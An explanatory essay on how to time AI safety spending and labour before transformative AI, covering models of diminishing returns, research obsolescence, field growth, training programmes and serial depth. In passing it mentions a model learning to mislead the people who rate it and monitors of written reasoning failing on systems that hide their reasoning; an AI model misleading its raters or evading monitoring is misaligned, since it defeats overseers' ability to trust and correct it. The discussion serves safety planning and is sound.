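# When to Spend Alignment Labour and Money Before Transformative AI

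## The timing question and the terms it needs

People who want advanced AI to go well have limited labour and money for safety work, and nobody knows how many years remain in which that work can help. They have to decide how much to spend now and how much to save for later. A funder with 100 million dollars could spend it all this year, spend 10 million a year for a decade, or invest it until the dangerous systems are close enough to study. A researcher with ten working years ahead could start on the technical problems tomorrow, or spend the first few years on further training or recruiting colleagues. Early work can address the wrong problems because the systems it concerns do not exist yet. Late work starts from better knowledge, and AI systems may do much of the labour, but it can come too late to help.

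### What the work is and what it must precede

*Alignment research* tries to make AI models pursue the goals their developers intend. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast AI development should run, counts alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and testing as parts of *safety research*, the wider effort to make models less likely to cause harm. Most arguments about timing apply to all three with little change.

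The deadline for this work is the arrival of *transformative AI*. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He meant AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to his colleague Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, most readers took the term to mean something much smaller, partly because business writers had already announced a far more modest "fourth industrial revolution". To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The first industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did.

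This definition depends on AI's effect on the world, so no test of a model's abilities can settle whether transformative AI has arrived. Much of the literature instead uses *AGI* (artificial general intelligence), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. AGI and transformative AI could arrive years apart. The effect on the world matters more to a planner than a benchmark score does, because safety work has to be ready before that effect occurs.

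*Takeoff* is the passage from AI that can automate AI research to AI far beyond human experts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that paper, takeoff begins with an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Much of AI research is software engineering, so an Automated Coder speeds up the research that produces its successors, which speed it up further. A takeoff is fast if it lasts months and slow if it lasts years. The *late window* is the period just before and during takeoff when AI systems can already help with safety research and the results still come in time.

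### Schedules and diminishing returns

A *schedule* is a plan for how much labour or money goes to safety work in each year until transformative AI arrives. Each year's work adds to a *stock of safety research*, which is the useful safety knowledge, tools and skill accumulated by a given date. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model of this kind for funders, in which the research stock includes skilled researchers and safe models as well as technical findings. A schedule's success depends on the size of the stock on the day AI arrives. Since nobody knows the day, a good schedule has to do tolerably well for many possible arrival dates.

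Stripped of most of its detail, the model comes down to one equation for money and one for research:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = rM - x \qquad\qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = x^{\eta} - \delta R$$

Here *M* is the money still in the fund, *x* is yearly spending and *R* is the stock of research. The *return on savings*, *r*, is the yearly growth of money the funder invests instead of spending. The *obsolescence rate*, δ, is the yearly rate at which finished research loses relevance.

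The exponent η represents *diminishing returns*. Spending *x* in a year adds *x* to the power η to the stock, and η lies between 0 and 1, so doubling the spending less than doubles the progress. Cook and Corlouer set η at 0.3 for research. Two to the power 0.3 is about 1.23, so a funder who doubles the year's budget gets about 23 percent more progress. Returns diminish because the best projects get money first, the next ones are weaker, and a foundation's staff can vet only so many proposals in a year.

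The table shows the consequence for a funder with 100 million dollars by comparing spending schedules. It assumes η = 0.3, ignores interest and obsolescence, and sets the result of spending evenly over ten years at 100.

| Schedule for 100 million dollars | Stock after 5 years | Stock after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the first year | 20 | 20 |
| 20 million a year for five years, then nothing | 62 | 62 |
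| 15 million a year for five years, then 5 million a year | 56 | 97 |
| 10 million a year throughout | 50 | 100 |
| 5 million a year for five years, then 15 million a year | 41 | 97 |

Spreading the money over ten years yields five times as much research as spending it all in one year. A moderate tilt in either direction reduces the ten-year total by only 3 percent, so diminishing returns alone favour an even schedule and give no reason to prefer leaning early or late. That choice has to depend on something else, such as when AI arrives. If it arrives after five years, the funder who started with 15 million a year has 13 percent more research than the funder who spent evenly. The first funder's schedule is an example of *front-loading*, which means doing a larger share of the work early than an even schedule would.

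The value of η is a guess. Cook, who supplied the estimates, gave a range of 0.1 to 0.6 and admitted to spending as little as five minutes on some of the model's inputs. Spreading the work is better anywhere in that range, but the size of the advantage varies. Concentrating the work in a single year achieves about 13 percent as much as an even schedule at η = 0.1 and 40 percent at η = 0.6.

Another kind of diminishing returns, easily confused with the first, applies to the total work a problem ever receives, whatever the year. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that if we have little idea how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the total, so going from 10 to 20 researcher-years helps as much as going from 100 to 200. This is a reason to work on the futures in which the total will be small, which are mostly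 those in which AI comes soon, but not a reason to spread spending evenly over the calendar.

### Saving money and saving labour

The funder and the researcher face different versions of the choice. A funder can invest money and spend it later. At a 5 percent return, 100 million dollars becomes about 163 million in ten years. But returns to spending diminish, so with η at 0.3, a budget 63 percent larger buys only about 16 percent more progress.

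Someone who does nothing useful this year cannot work two years' worth next year, so researchers must decide how to use each year as it comes. One option is to turn present labour into something that lasts. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) listed several ways to do this, including acquiring skills, bringing other people into the field, and earning money to invest. All of them take time to bring benefits. Suppose two years of training make a researcher 25 percent more productive. Over ten years she breaks even, because her eight years of work after training are worth ten ordinary ones. If transformative AI arrives after five years, her three years of work after training are worth 3.75 ordinary ones, less than the five she could have worked without it.

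Saved money takes time to turn back into labour, which weakens the case for saving. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking explained that organisations need calendar time to hire, expand and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. The same post names staff time as the main limit on what the foundation can achieve. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into the field, but identifies a shortage of grantmakers as the obstacle. A funder who saves for a final sprint therefore depends on there being people, or AI systems, to hire when it begins.

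The difference also affects which futures each should prepare for. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the research group Forethought compared how much good a given effort would do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concluded that people who can do useful work immediately have the strongest case for focusing on the near scenario, where skilled people are scarce and there is little time to train more. Funders do better to prepare for somewhat later scenarios, which give new organisations time to grow enough to use large sums. Forethought described this as a rough research note and expressed limited confidence in its methods. The conclusion about funders depends heavily on how quickly they can find people to fund, which Coefficient Giving and others are now trying to change.

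### What pushes work later and what pushes it earlier

Four considerations favour waiting. The first, which Ord calls *nearsightedness*, is that the further off a risk is, the less clearly we can see what will matter, so early work more often goes to the wrong problem. The second is obsolescence, as early research loses value when AI developers abandon the methods it was about. The third is returns on savings, which give a patient funder more money to spend. The fourth is *tool growth*, *g*, the yearly growth rate of the amount of safety research a dollar buys as research tools, above all AI systems, improve.

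But there are four reasons to spend early. First, people in a field teach and recruit others, so someone who joins early has more years to bring in more people. Second, some research has great *serial depth*, meaning that it has many steps that must be done in sequence, whatever the budget. Third, transformative AI may arrive before the work is done. The *arrival rate*, *q*, is the chance per year that it arrives given that it has not yet arrived. At 10 percent a year, work due in five years has only a 59 percent chance of being in time. Fourth, a short late window leaves little room to use what a funder has saved. If η is 0.3 and the tools are equally good, spending the same money over two months instead of two years produces less than a fifth of the research.

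Several of these quantities are yearly rates, so a rough comparison is possible without a proper model. Suppose a funder holds back one dollar for a year. If savings return 5 percent and tools improve by 10 percent, the dollar then buys 15.5 percent more research. If the arrival rate is 10 percent, that research has a 90 percent chance of coming in time, so waiting yields 1.04 dollars' worth of research in expectation, which is close to a tie. If tools improve by 20 percent a year, the figure is 1.13, and waiting is better. With the slower tools and a 20 percent arrival rate, it falls to 0.92. The inputs are only illustrations, and the calculation ignores diminishing returns, obsolescence and growth of the field. Still, it shows why informed people disagree, since the answer changes within a range of values that nobody can yet rule out.

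### From decades to the next few years

When Ord wrote in 2014, experts in one survey had given even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He thought that with that much time, people should mainly steer and enlarge the field first and leave most direct research for later. A year later, Cotton-Barratt, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that uncertainty about the date was a reason to do more direct research soon.

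The sums and the horizon have both changed since. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and by late 2026 it was on course to commit more than $1 billion that year. The funder with $100 million is therefore no longer unusually large. One reason the foundation gave for the increase is that many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within the next few years. It has a team that works only on what to do in that case. Its other teams still hedge across longer horizons, and it considers most of its work worth doing even if AI takes much longer.

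Part of the discussion is now about timing within the takeoff. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) concerns whether the computing power an AI company sets aside for safety should be used early or late in the takeoff. Ord considered this choice on a scale of decades, but in a fast takeoff a company would have to make it within months, while the models it is studying are also doing the research.

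## How early work loses value

Ord's main reason for waiting was nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far into the future. Other things being equal, it makes an hour of research worth more the later it is done. He gave the example of someone who considers AI the largest threat to humanity's future and spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. He wrote that nobody could blame her for failing to foresee the future, but that she had put herself "unnecessarily at the mercy of bad luck".

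### Ways for early research to miss

Her ten years can lose their value in four ways. AI may not be the most serious risk. If it is, she may have taken the wrong approach, because a different part of AI mattered more or because regulation would have done more good than technical research. Even if she chose well, mainstream AI researchers may have done the same work anyway for their own reasons. Later tools may also make the work easy. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, are studying how far AI can automate the slow process of proposing a fix for a misbehaving model, running the experiment and checking that the fix works in new situations.

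Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He gave no calculation, but several moderate losses multiplied together can produce a figure like his. Suppose early research is half as likely as later research to concern the right risk and, if it does, half as likely to take the right approach. Suppose also that others had a 40 percent chance of doing the early research anyway, and that later tools halve the labour and money it requires. Its relative value is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent.

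Those inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on the researcher's situation. A researcher who is already confident that AI is the right risk to work on can drop the first factor, which doubles the figure to 15 percent. If she also works on models that may lead directly to transformative AI, her approach might be 80 percent as likely to be right as a later one, which raises the figure to 24 percent. Ord's guess was about a danger decades away, so it is a poor guide to the value of research done three years ahead.

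The four losses also have different causes. One occurs because tools improve, which makes later research easier even for someone with perfect foresight. The other three come from ignorance. A researcher who waits can see which risk is serious and which problems others have already solved, and can choose what to work on accordingly.

### Misdirection and obsolescence

Research is *misdirected* if it was never relevant, like a proof about a kind of AI that nobody builds. It is *obsolete* if its relevance has faded, like a method for finding faults in a type of model that developers have stopped using. Misdirection discounts the value of early work once, and better information reduces that discount. Obsolescence reduces the value further every year, however well the researcher chose the topic.

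If transformative AI arrives on a known date *T*, and a researcher does a piece of work at time *t*, the share of its value that remains on arrival is

$$\text{value} = e^{-\delta (T-t)}$$

where δ is the obsolescence rate. The half-life, the time it takes to lose half the value, is about 0.69 divided by δ. To include misdirection, multiply the whole expression by the probability that the work was relevant in the first place.

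Cook and Corlouer estimated δ by guessing that between 1 and 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. They converted this into a δ of roughly 0.12 to 0.03, or half-lives of about 6 and 22 years, but they divided by 38 years instead of the 28 between 2022 and 2050. Dividing by 28 gives a δ of 0.164 to 0.043 and half-lives of about 4 and 16 years. Their model uses a δ of 0.03, with a 90 percent interval of 0.01 to 0.2.

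| Source of δ | δ | Half-life (years) | Value left after 3 years | After 10 years | After 28 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of their interval | 0.01 | 69 | 97% | 90% | 76% |
| Value in their model | 0.03 | 23 | 91% | 74% | 43% |
| Guess that 30% stays useful | 0.043 | 16 | 88% | 65% | 30% |
| Guess that 1% stays useful | 0.164 | 4 | 61% | 19% | 1% |
| High end of their interval | 0.2 | 3.5 | 55% | 14% | 0.4% |

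The adopted value leaves 43 percent of the research useful in 2050, more than the most optimistic guess. This is partly justified because that guess covered only work on language models, while the stock of research also includes skilled people. All of these numbers are guesses not based on data, and they imply a loss over ten years of anywhere from 10 to 86 percent.

Under this formula, obsolescence favours waiting, because postponing a piece of work by one year multiplies its value when AI arrives by *e* to the power δ, however many years remain. The gain is 3 percent at δ = 0.03, which is less than a 5 percent return on savings, and 18 percent at δ = 0.164. When the arrival date is unknown, a planner must weigh this gain against the chance that AI arrives before the work is done.

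### How fast machine-learning research ages

No one seems to have measured δ for alignment research directly, but several studies measure something close to it in machine learning as a whole. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) followed 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cite them and counted the papers that used a model as a research tool. Use of a model typically rises, peaks and declines. Models released in 2019 took 4.0 years to peak, compared with 1.5 years for those released in 2023. A model's lifespan, meaning the time its use stays above half the peak, was 23 percent shorter for each later year of release. At that rate, a model released five years after another would have a lifespan little more than a quarter as long.

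The study measures which tools scientists choose, not how long findings about models stay useful, and a finding made on a 2021 model may still hold for its successors. If findings lost value as quickly as the models themselves, δ would rise over time, and a constant rate would understate future losses.

Reference lists give another indication. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) found that between 2013 and 2022 the average age of the works that papers cite fell by 43 percent in the AI-related branches of computer science, and by only 4 percent in the others it examined. Part of that fall may have nothing to do with obsolescence. When a field grows quickly, most of its literature is recent, so reference lists get younger even if old papers keep their value. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models, gives a correction for growth:

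$$h = \frac{\log \frac{1}{2}}{\log a + \log b}$$

Here *h* is the half-life, *a* is the factor by which references shrink with each year of age, and *b* is the factor by which the literature grows each year. The uncorrected half-life leaves out log *b*. If references fall by 13 percent with each year of age, the uncorrected half-life is 5 years. If the literature also grows by 10 percent a year, the corrected half-life is 16 years. The same reference lists could therefore support either end of the range that Cook and Corlouer's guess implies.

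Citations to a paper can also fall because its idea has succeeded, so citation counts alone can make such work look obsolete. The review's example is the Nash equilibrium, which is so familiar that economists use the name without citing the original paper.

Claims about what current AI can do probably age fastest. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compared the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and about half of the abstracts audited drew conclusions about "AI" in general. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 publications and found that the newest model named was typically about nine months old when the publication appeared. Despite its title, the paper warns against inferring a predictable rate of decay, because the sample was chosen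 by hand and a model's age doesn't show whether a mechanism found in it will last. A 500-day-old study may still be the best source on what it measured, while a 20-day-old benchmark may already be misleading. Using a single δ for all safety research therefore hides a large difference in how long results about one model and results about how models work stay useful.

### A method that lasted and an agenda that did not

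Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known piece of early alignment research to become standard practice. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which output they will prefer. Further training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the approach in 2017, using simulated robots and video games, and OpenAI finished its first project applying it to language models in 2019.

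According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, RLHF made the success of ChatGPT's release possible and is now one of several steps in *post-training*, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. A statistical survey with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reports that AI models can take over the comparisons, and that on summarisation and dialogue they can match human feedback at much lower cost. It also describes how an automatic check can replace the preferences altogether for tasks with checkable answers. Human raters have lost part of their role, but models are still trained from a learned judgment of quality. Under the exponential formula, research from 2017 would start losing value at once, but this research became more valuable for at least five years.

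RLHF is weaker evidence against Ord than it looks. Companies needed a method like it to sell chatbots and would probably have developed one, so the early researchers may have brought it forward by only a few years. Some people in the safety community even think RLHF did harm, because it made AI more useful and drew more investment into the race to build it. Its intended successors also came too early. Some involved AI systems debating each other in front of a human judge or splitting a hard question into easier ones, and these ideas worked poorly on models of GPT-3's generation.

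From 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concentrated on *agent foundations*, mathematical work on questions such as how an ideal agent should make decisions. Nobody knew how developers would build advanced AI, and MIRI sensibly responded to this nearsightedness by looking for concepts that would apply to any design. By 2016 it was also planning a second agenda, closer to the machine learning of the day.

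In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, senior staff reported that they now thought AGI was likely to come sooner than they had believed. That year the institute began shifting effort towards research suited to experiments in code, although its *2017 in review* (2018) still listed an expanded form of agent foundations as a major focus. The engineering-heavy work was MIRI's main focus until 2020, followed by several years of reorientation. The machine-learning agenda ended when the two researchers behind it left, according to the *Agent foundations* page of Issa Rice's personal wiki.

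It is hard to call agent foundations misdirected or obsolete. Nobody refuted the theory, some researchers at MIRI continued working on it, and the institute changed its priorities partly because it expected to have less time. The other agenda stopped because staff left, which fits another cause of loss that Cook and Corlouer mention, that people lose or forget research. A list of abandoned agendas would therefore overstate how much early work became irrelevant. Still, agent foundations, which was meant to apply to any future AI, lost its central place at MIRI within a few years, while RLHF, which was first tried on video games, is still in use. Two cases picked with hindsight can't show how often early work loses its value, since people remember RLHF because it lasted.

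Recent comments by researchers on how well such work carries over are cautious. Trišović cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that language models trained to grade other models' answers do poorly on answers from newer models. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic described current alignment research as still "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, expected that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond people. Because this kind of loss depends on how capable the models are, a yearly rate describes it badly, and in a fast takeoff it could come within months.

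How much early work remains useful would also depend on the type of research. Tests that look only at behaviour could work with little change on a very different kind of AI, but methods that monitor a model's written reasoning would be useless on a system that doesn't write out its reasoning.

### What early work teaches

A reader of Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued for doing at least some direct research early, saying that concrete work teaches things that no amount of abstract theorising would. The reader compared this to agile software development, in which programmers build something small, see how it behaves and decide what to do next. On this view, researchers should try several lines of work, publish what they find so that the effort is not wasted, and continue with the most promising.

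Ord had already accepted part of this, allowing that some specialist research might have to come early to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention. He valued such work for its effect on what people do later. His critic thought the direct results counted too, because somebody has to do the research eventually.

RLHF shows how an experiment can reveal which problems are real. Before 2017, many machine-learning researchers thought human judgments were too expensive to train AI on, but the first experiments succeeded with a manageable number. This made alignment proposals for getting around the expected shortage less urgent and let researchers turn to harder problems, such as a model that learns to mislead the people who rate it.

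Early research can be worth funding even if its lessons are modest. If Ord's guess is right, early research is worth a tenth as much as later research. A funder who spends a tenth of the budget early would then get 1 percent of what the whole budget could have achieved later from the early work, and 90 percent from the rest. The funder breaks even if the early lessons make the later research 10 percent more valuable, for instance by raising the chance that it addresses the right problem from 50 to 55 percent. Diminishing returns lower that threshold, because the last tenth of a large late budget buys the least. A researcher who spends years on one narrow subject may never reach that threshold, as the forum reader also warned.

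## How early work gains value

Ord's essay for the Global Priorities Project describes kinds of labour done only for their effect on later work: setting a field's course, improving one's own abilities, and growing the field. They achieve more when more of that work is still to come. Ord also thought them less vulnerable to nearsightedness, because a recruit or a sum of money, unlike a finished proof, can move to whatever problem turns out to matter. His remaining reason to start early, serial depth, applies to research itself.

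### Course setting and self-improvement

Course setting means working out that a group is heading the wrong way and redirecting it. Ord's example is a community that trains specialists against one risk when it should be building more general skills. Each year of delay adds more specialists. Suppose a field of 600 researchers spends a tenth of its effort on work that will prove useless. Redirecting that effort with eight years left gains 480 researcher-years of useful work, and waiting another three years reduces the gain to 300.

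Singapore has tried to do this for the whole field. It convened researchers in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on research priorities, partly so that investment in safety would keep pace with AI capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026), from the country's AI safety institute, came out of the second meeting and builds on the list from the first. Such a list sets a course only if it changes what researchers and funders do, which is hard to observe. If it needs revising after a year, it also steers less later work than Ord's example assumes. Nearsightedness affects course setting too, because someone has to know which direction is better. Unlike advice to build general skills, a list of technical problems requires a forecast of which risk will dominate.

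Ord used "self-improvement" to mean lasting gains that need little upkeep, such as training, better time management or political influence. ARENA, a London course in the machine-learning skills needed for safety research, lasts five weeks. The 26 people who finished it in June 2026 guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks, though one thought the main benefit was structure and motivation, not speed.

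If transformative AI is three years away, five weeks of training make up for the lost work time if they raise a researcher's productivity by at least 3.3 percent. A two-year degree would have to triple her output. With 20 years left, the required gains fall to about 0.5 percent and 11 percent. Short courses are therefore worth taking on almost any view of when AI will arrive, while a long degree is likely to be worthwhile only if AI does not arrive soon.

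Organisations can improve themselves too, and Ord thought reducing their risk of collapse was particularly important. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024 after 19 years. Its former staff kept their skills, but the institute can no longer bring newcomers into the field.

### The arithmetic of growth

*Movement building* is persuading other people to give part of their labour or money to a cause, including to further recruitment. Ord wrote that an extra hour of it early on could very well produce a hundred extra hours of labour later. Whether it does depends on how many years remain. If a year of recruiting brings in *n* people who would otherwise have done something else, and they start useful work *L* years after the recruiting begins, the number of research years it yields before AI arrives in year *T* is

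$$k = n\,(T - L)$$

A year of recruiting beats a year of direct research when *k* > 1, that is, when *T* > *L* + 1/*n*. The table gives *k* for a lag of two years, and all its inputs are illustrative.

| Extra researchers per year of recruiting (*n*) | Years needed to break even | AI arrives in 3 years | In 8 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 9 |
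| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 12 | 36 |

If AI is three years away, only the very effective recruiter does better than a researcher. At 20 years even the least effective one does, but this comparison overstates the value of recruiting because it ignores people leaving. If a tenth of recruits drop out each year, the 9 in the middle row falls to about 4. Later work is also better informed, which favours recruiting. If a research year done later is worth twice one done now, the least effective recruiter breaks even after 4.5 years instead of 7.

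No value in the table comes near 100, because the table leaves out recruits who bring in further recruits. If they do so without doing less research, and the group grows by 10 percent a year, the middle row becomes 0.5, 4 and 25, and it reaches 100 after about 32 years. Ord expected most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years ahead, so his figure was reasonable for that horizon, but it is too high for someone who expects transformative AI within eight years.

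Ord cautioned that growth slows once the most easily reached people have joined. If a movement will spend most of its life at that plateau, recruiting benefits it in much the same way as self-improvement. In his example, an organisation that learns to raise a million dollars a year instead of 10,000 gains 990,000 dollars each year, but this gain doesn't compound. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may fill with noise, lose its core values or collapse.

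Direct research also recruits people, which narrows the gap between spending a year on research and spending it on recruiting. A reader of Ord's essay remarked that if you only talk about doing research, you attract people who like to talk about research. Ord thought that early results might give the subject enough academic standing to draw in mainstream scientists, and that a movement which stayed abstract for too long would struggle to survive. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) points out that recruiting can't always be the better choice.

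### A model of money and people

The table treats recruiting as one person's decision, but a whole movement has to divide both its money and its members between recruiting and direct work each year. Sempere (2021) looked for the best division in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*. He had the effective altruism movement in mind, which funds malaria nets as well as work on existential risk.

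Two quantities describe the movement at any moment, its money *M* and its people *P*. In the simpler of two versions, they change as follows:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = rM - x_D - x_B \qquad\qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = B - \omega P$$

Here *r* is the return on savings, and *x* with a subscript is yearly spending, on direct work (*D*) or on movement building (*B*). Some members do direct work and the others recruit. Money and labour together produce *B* new members a year, while a share ω of the existing ones leave or die. The movement chooses its spending and its division of labour to maximise

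$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,\frac{D^{1-\theta}}{1-\theta}\,dt$$

where *D* is the amount of direct work done at time *t*. The number θ sets how quickly extra direct work loses value, as it does when charities send each further batch of malaria nets to places that need them less. (At θ = 1 the fraction becomes a logarithm.) The discount rate ρ makes later work count for less. It combines any preference for the present with the yearly risk that a catastrophe, a seizure of assets or a change in members' values puts an end to the good the movement can do. The other version lets members earn money to donate and lets the movement hire outsiders.

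Sempere's main result concerns patient movements, those for which ρ is below *r* − γθ, where γ is the yearly growth of labour productivity. With a 5 percent return, 2 percent productivity growth and θ at 1, a movement is patient if its discount rate is under 3 percent. Under certain assumptions about diminishing returns to recruiting, the membership of such a movement eventually settles at a fixed size, with a fixed share doing direct work and the rest recruiting. Spending on both activities keeps rising exponentially, but almost always at different rates, so nearly all the money eventually goes to the activity in which money substitutes better for scarce labour. Sempere calls the outcome "Ponzi-esque" if that activity is recruiting and "single-minded" if it is direct work.

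He and Trammell also changed their minds about taking well-paid jobs in order to donate. On a podcast in March 2020, Trammell had argued that this remained as valuable as ever because the balance between the movement's money and its labour merely fluctuates. Working through the model convinced them that he was wrong and that people should eventually move from such jobs to recruiting and direct work as the money accumulates. The present shortage of grantmakers, despite billions in prospective donations, fits that conclusion, but the model describes the very long run and doesn't establish when the change should come.

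Sempere's model applies poorly to AI safety. Safety research done after transformative AI arrives no longer helps, so the discount rate ρ should include the arrival rate. If that rate is 10 percent a year, the movement is far too impatient for the main result to hold. The model also assumes that direct work does good immediately, whereas safety research becomes useful only when transformative AI arrives. Sempere acknowledged that he had not modelled either a movement that lowers the risk of catastrophe or research that makes later work more efficient, both of which are among the main aims of safety researchers.

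### How fast the field is growing

A 2025 count, mostly from organisations' websites, found about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and 500 more on governance, policy and advocacy. The same analyst's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. A curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 gives growth of 21 percent a year, a rate that doubles the technical workforce in a little over three and a half years.

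These numbers are rough. The count leaves out most people who work on safety without describing themselves that way, and it seems to miss many Chinese groups. A member of one American academic centre put its technical staff at about 18, but the count had 10. The count may also be too high in places. A member of a Cambridge institute listed with 25 governance staff guessed that only a quarter of its work was relevant. Still, the field is small. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that the people who work on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

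At 21 percent growth a year, 600 researchers would become about 1,100 in three years, 2,800 in eight and, if growth did not plateau, 27,000 in 20. The coming year's research would then make up 27 percent of all the research done from now until AI arrives if that takes three years, but only 6 percent if it takes eight. So the later AI arrives, the smaller the share of the total that a year of direct work now contributes, and the more later work there is for course setting to improve.

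Training programmes are the best-documented part of this growth. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months, had 631 alumni by August 2026, up from 446 fellows around the start of the year. It reports that 75 percent of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security and that a tenth of its alumni have co-founded safety start-ups. Marius Hobbhahn, an alumnus who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the fellowship. He now mentors fellows himself, an example of the compounding that Ord described.

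If three-quarters of the 185 alumni added in 2026 stay in the field, that is about 140 people. At 21 percent annual growth, a field of 600 researchers would add only 126 in a full year, from all programmes and universities combined. Some of the new alumni work on governance, which the 600 excludes. If that doesn't explain the difference, either the field is growing faster than it used to or many fellows were already in it when they started their fellowships.

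That second possibility matters for *n*, which counts only people who would not have come anyway. Eight of ARENA's 26 finishers already worked in AI safety or held fellowships when they arrived. Six had full-time safety jobs lined up by the end, but all six had accepted them before the course began. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 of the 123 respondents said they had gained research skill and 30 said a stronger CV. A better CV may only help someone get a post that somebody else would have filled. The respondents had also chosen to answer, and the analysis treats their results as an upper bound on the programme's effect.

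Recruiting also takes senior researchers' time. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that summer's cohort was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. If each mentor gave one day a week for 12 weeks, mentoring took about five researcher-years. If the programme brought in only ten people who would not otherwise have entered the field, each year of mentoring still added two people, as in the bottom row of the table. The mentoring time and the number of people added are both guesses, and the estimate ignores staff and money, but it shows that a programme can be worthwhile even if most of its fellows would have entered the field anyway.

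The lag is easier to estimate. People who applied by September 2026 start their fellowship in January 2027 and finish in April. Most then seek an extension of 6 to 12 months, and more than 80 percent of them get one. Those who do would move on to other posts 13 to 19 months after first applying, although they do supervised research during much of that time.

Neither MATS nor ARENA is close to running out of interested people. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's 120 places in summer 2026, and ARENA had 571 applications. Mentors and funded posts seem to be scarcer, and MATS is moving to three cohorts a year to train more people. In China the main shortage is money. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes ambitious graduates who want to work on AI safety full-time but find almost no independent organisations able to employ them, partly because charity law places philanthropy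 under Communist Party leadership. In places like this, a year of recruiting adds little to research until someone creates jobs for the recruits.

### Serial depth

Ten researchers working for one year have as many hours as one researcher working for ten. They often can't do the same research, because some steps depend on the results of others. Nobody can design a fix for a flaw that nobody has found, or test the fix before it exists. If a project contains *W* years of work for one person, and its longest chain of dependent steps takes *D* years, then a team of *n* people needs at least

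$$\text{time} \ge \max\left(\frac{W}{n},\, D\right)$$

Suppose a project requires ten person-years of work, and its longest chain of tasks that must be done in order takes four years. One person needs ten years to finish it, two people need at least five, and three or more need at least four.

Real teams do worse than this minimum. A researcher who works alone for ten years carries everything she has learned into the next step, whereas ten people, who form 45 pairs, have to explain their findings to one another. Ord cited *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers to a software project often fails to speed it up. He compared deep research to a skyscraper, whose builders have to finish the structure of one storey before they start the next.

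If a chain of steps that must be done in order takes six years and AI arrives in three, no amount of money can finish it in time, and starting is worthwhile only if partial results help. If AI arrives in eight years, the work must begin within two years. With 20 years left, researchers could wait 14 years, learn more about what matters, and still finish. Serial depth is therefore a strong reason to start now when the remaining time is, or might be, only slightly longer than the chain takes.

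People disagree about how long the chains of serial work in alignment research are, and Ord was less certain of serial depth than of his other reasons. He saw that saving all research for the last possible year would be foolish. But the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most, and he could not tell whether the benefit of starting early outweighed the risk of working on the wrong problem.

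MATS has since launched a residency for experienced researchers because, it says, the foundational problems often need "years of sustained, concentrated effort". Its examples include overseeing AI systems whose work humans can no longer adequately review, and building safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. This is weak evidence for long chains of sequential steps. MATS has a reason to stress the need for long posts because it offers them, and a problem can take years of effort even if its steps can be done in parallel. The posts last at most two years, about as long as the delays in Ord's business examples.

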